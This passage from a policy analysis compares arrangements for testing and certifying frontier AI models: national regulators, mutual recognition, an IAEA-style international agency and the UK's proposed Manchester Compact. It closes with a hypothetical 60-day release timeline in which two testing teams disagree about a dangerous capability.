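- the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, for example 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk
- the companies that train such models
- large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips

The developer or an outside tester would evaluate each model, and the home regulator would control its release. Countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country advanced chips. The certifying agency could make imposing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be automatic unless a government left the system, although if one large market left, others could follow.

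Belfield's international agency would be more intrusive, because it would monitor companies and data centres directly. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Critics object that governments do not agree on the danger from AI and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield answers that testing will produce evidence about the danger, and that inspectors can find the huge data centres that training requires even if they cannot see the software.

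Belfield's plan relies on new generations of models arriving only every year or two, which would keep the work manageable. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so inspectors would probably be much busier than Belfield expected. Putting inspectors in place would also take years. The IAEA did not agree on its template for inspection agreements until thirteen years after its founding.

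Secrecy is a serious problem for either agency. Its staff would need to understand the latest training methods to write good standards, but a rival government could use the agency to learn those methods. Trager and colleagues reply that home regulators would deal with the most advanced companies, so the agency would need far fewer secrets. It could protect those secrets the way the IAEA protects intelligence: only a few staff see the material, they sign confidentiality agreements, and governments can brief the director privately. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it.

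Trager and colleagues accept that governments would still withhold some information. For instance, the United States might tell the agency to require a particular hacking test but refuse to say which weakness it was worried about. Other members would then have to decide whether to trust the recommendation.

The agency's board would need to satisfy both the countries that build the best models and those that only use them. The IAEA reserves seats for the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with other seats for countries that have no frontier developers. Smaller countries could ask the agency to monitor companies on their territory, which would save them the cost of their own testing institute, but these countries would remain responsible for penalties.

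This service would give smaller countries information but not necessarily influence. Adan and colleagues argue that access to testing can deepen dependence if others still choose the questions and methods. In the Network's 2025 tests of AI agents, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the Network, and there is no record that Kenya, where many people speak Kiswahili, ran the models. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the testing and be free to publish. An international agency could write those rights into its founding agreement.

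On 22 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That wording leaves much undecided. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes options ranging from countries reporting on their own compliance to international inspections of data centres, and governments that support self-reporting may well refuse inspections.

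### What the Manchester Compact would commit states to

Britain's proposal for international agreement is less specific than any of the four. On 30 November Andy Burnham announced that the UK would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
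- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The Compact does not yet commit any state to anything. It has no agreed text or signatories, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. Britain has promised that its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

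The aim on independent experts matters most for model testing. It leaves open who the experts would be, whether they would see a model before release, and what would happen if they found something dangerous. Britain could meet it with voluntary tests and the EU with compulsory ones. All four proposals would fit the wording, so signing the Compact would not settle the choice between them.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. Virkkunen has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, because of hostility between the US and China, American chip controls and fears of spying. The G20 includes both countries and works by consensus, so any text they both accept will probably be vague about inspections.

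The standards may also need frequent revision. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, in its letter to Burnham, wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and saw no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. If the Compact specified particular tests, they could be out of date before all the members had adopted them.

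### One model due in 60 days

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in the EU, the UK and the US in 60 days, and one of the four arrangements is in force. Two teams test the model in parallel. One correctly finds that it can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus, while the other finds no such ability.

The times here are invented. Setting up access takes 7 days, a full test takes 14, a joint rerun of the disputed test takes 7, repairing the safeguards takes 10, and checking the repair takes 5.

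| Step | One European body | Institutes and regulators | Mutual recognition | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up access | Days 1–7 | Days 1–7 | Days 1–7 | Days 1–7 |
| Two tests in parallel | Days 8–21 | Days 8–21 | Days 8–21 | Days 8–21 |
| Settle the disagreement | Days 22–28 | Days 22–33 | Days 22–42 | Days 22–28 |
| Repair the safeguards | Days 29–38 | Days 34–43 | Days 43–52 | Days 29–38 |
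| Check the repair | Days 39–43 | Days 44–48 | Days 53–57 | Days 39–43 |
| Days to spare | 17 | 12 | 3 | 17 |

The European body can order its two teams to compare their logs and run the disputed test together. It can also keep the model off the EU market until the repair works. The developer would probably release the repaired version everywhere, but the European body could not stop it from launching the dangerous version in Britain or America.

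If the testers are UK AISI and CAISI, they can also arrange a joint rerun, as long as neither government objects. The regulators then need five days, according to the table, to read both reports and ask about gaps. They might still reach different decisions from the same evidence. For example, the EU could block the release while the US allowed it.

Under mutual recognition, a clean result from one accredited tester could have cleared the model in all three markets on day 21. A second tester disagreed, so the authorities have two valid but contradictory results, and neither tester can overrule the other. A third accredited tester needs 7 days to set up and 14 to test. The authorities could save a week by choosing the third tester and arranging its access at the start. The EU's procedure for disputed medicines can take months, so they could not copy it.

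The international agency does not examine the model. It certified the American regulator earlier, and its standards require regulators to investigate disputed findings. If the regulator investigates, the repair is ready by day 43. If it accepts the clean result instead, the agency can investigate the regulator, but probably not before the release. The EU and the UK could threaten to close their markets to American AI, but that would be far out of proportion to one disputed test, so they would still need the power to refuse a single model.

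Whichever arrangement applies, its rules should specify whether the developer must delay the release while the testers disagree. Without such a rule, a developer could cite the favourable result and launch on time. Waiting makes sense in this case because the first team has logs of the model giving the help.

The schedules also allow only 10 days for repairing the model's safeguards. If the developer had to retrain the model for 30 days instead, all four arrangements would miss the release date. The two fastest would finish on day 63 and mutual recognition on day 77. Testing would then finish before the launch only if the developer chose to postpone it or an authority had the power to make the developer wait.
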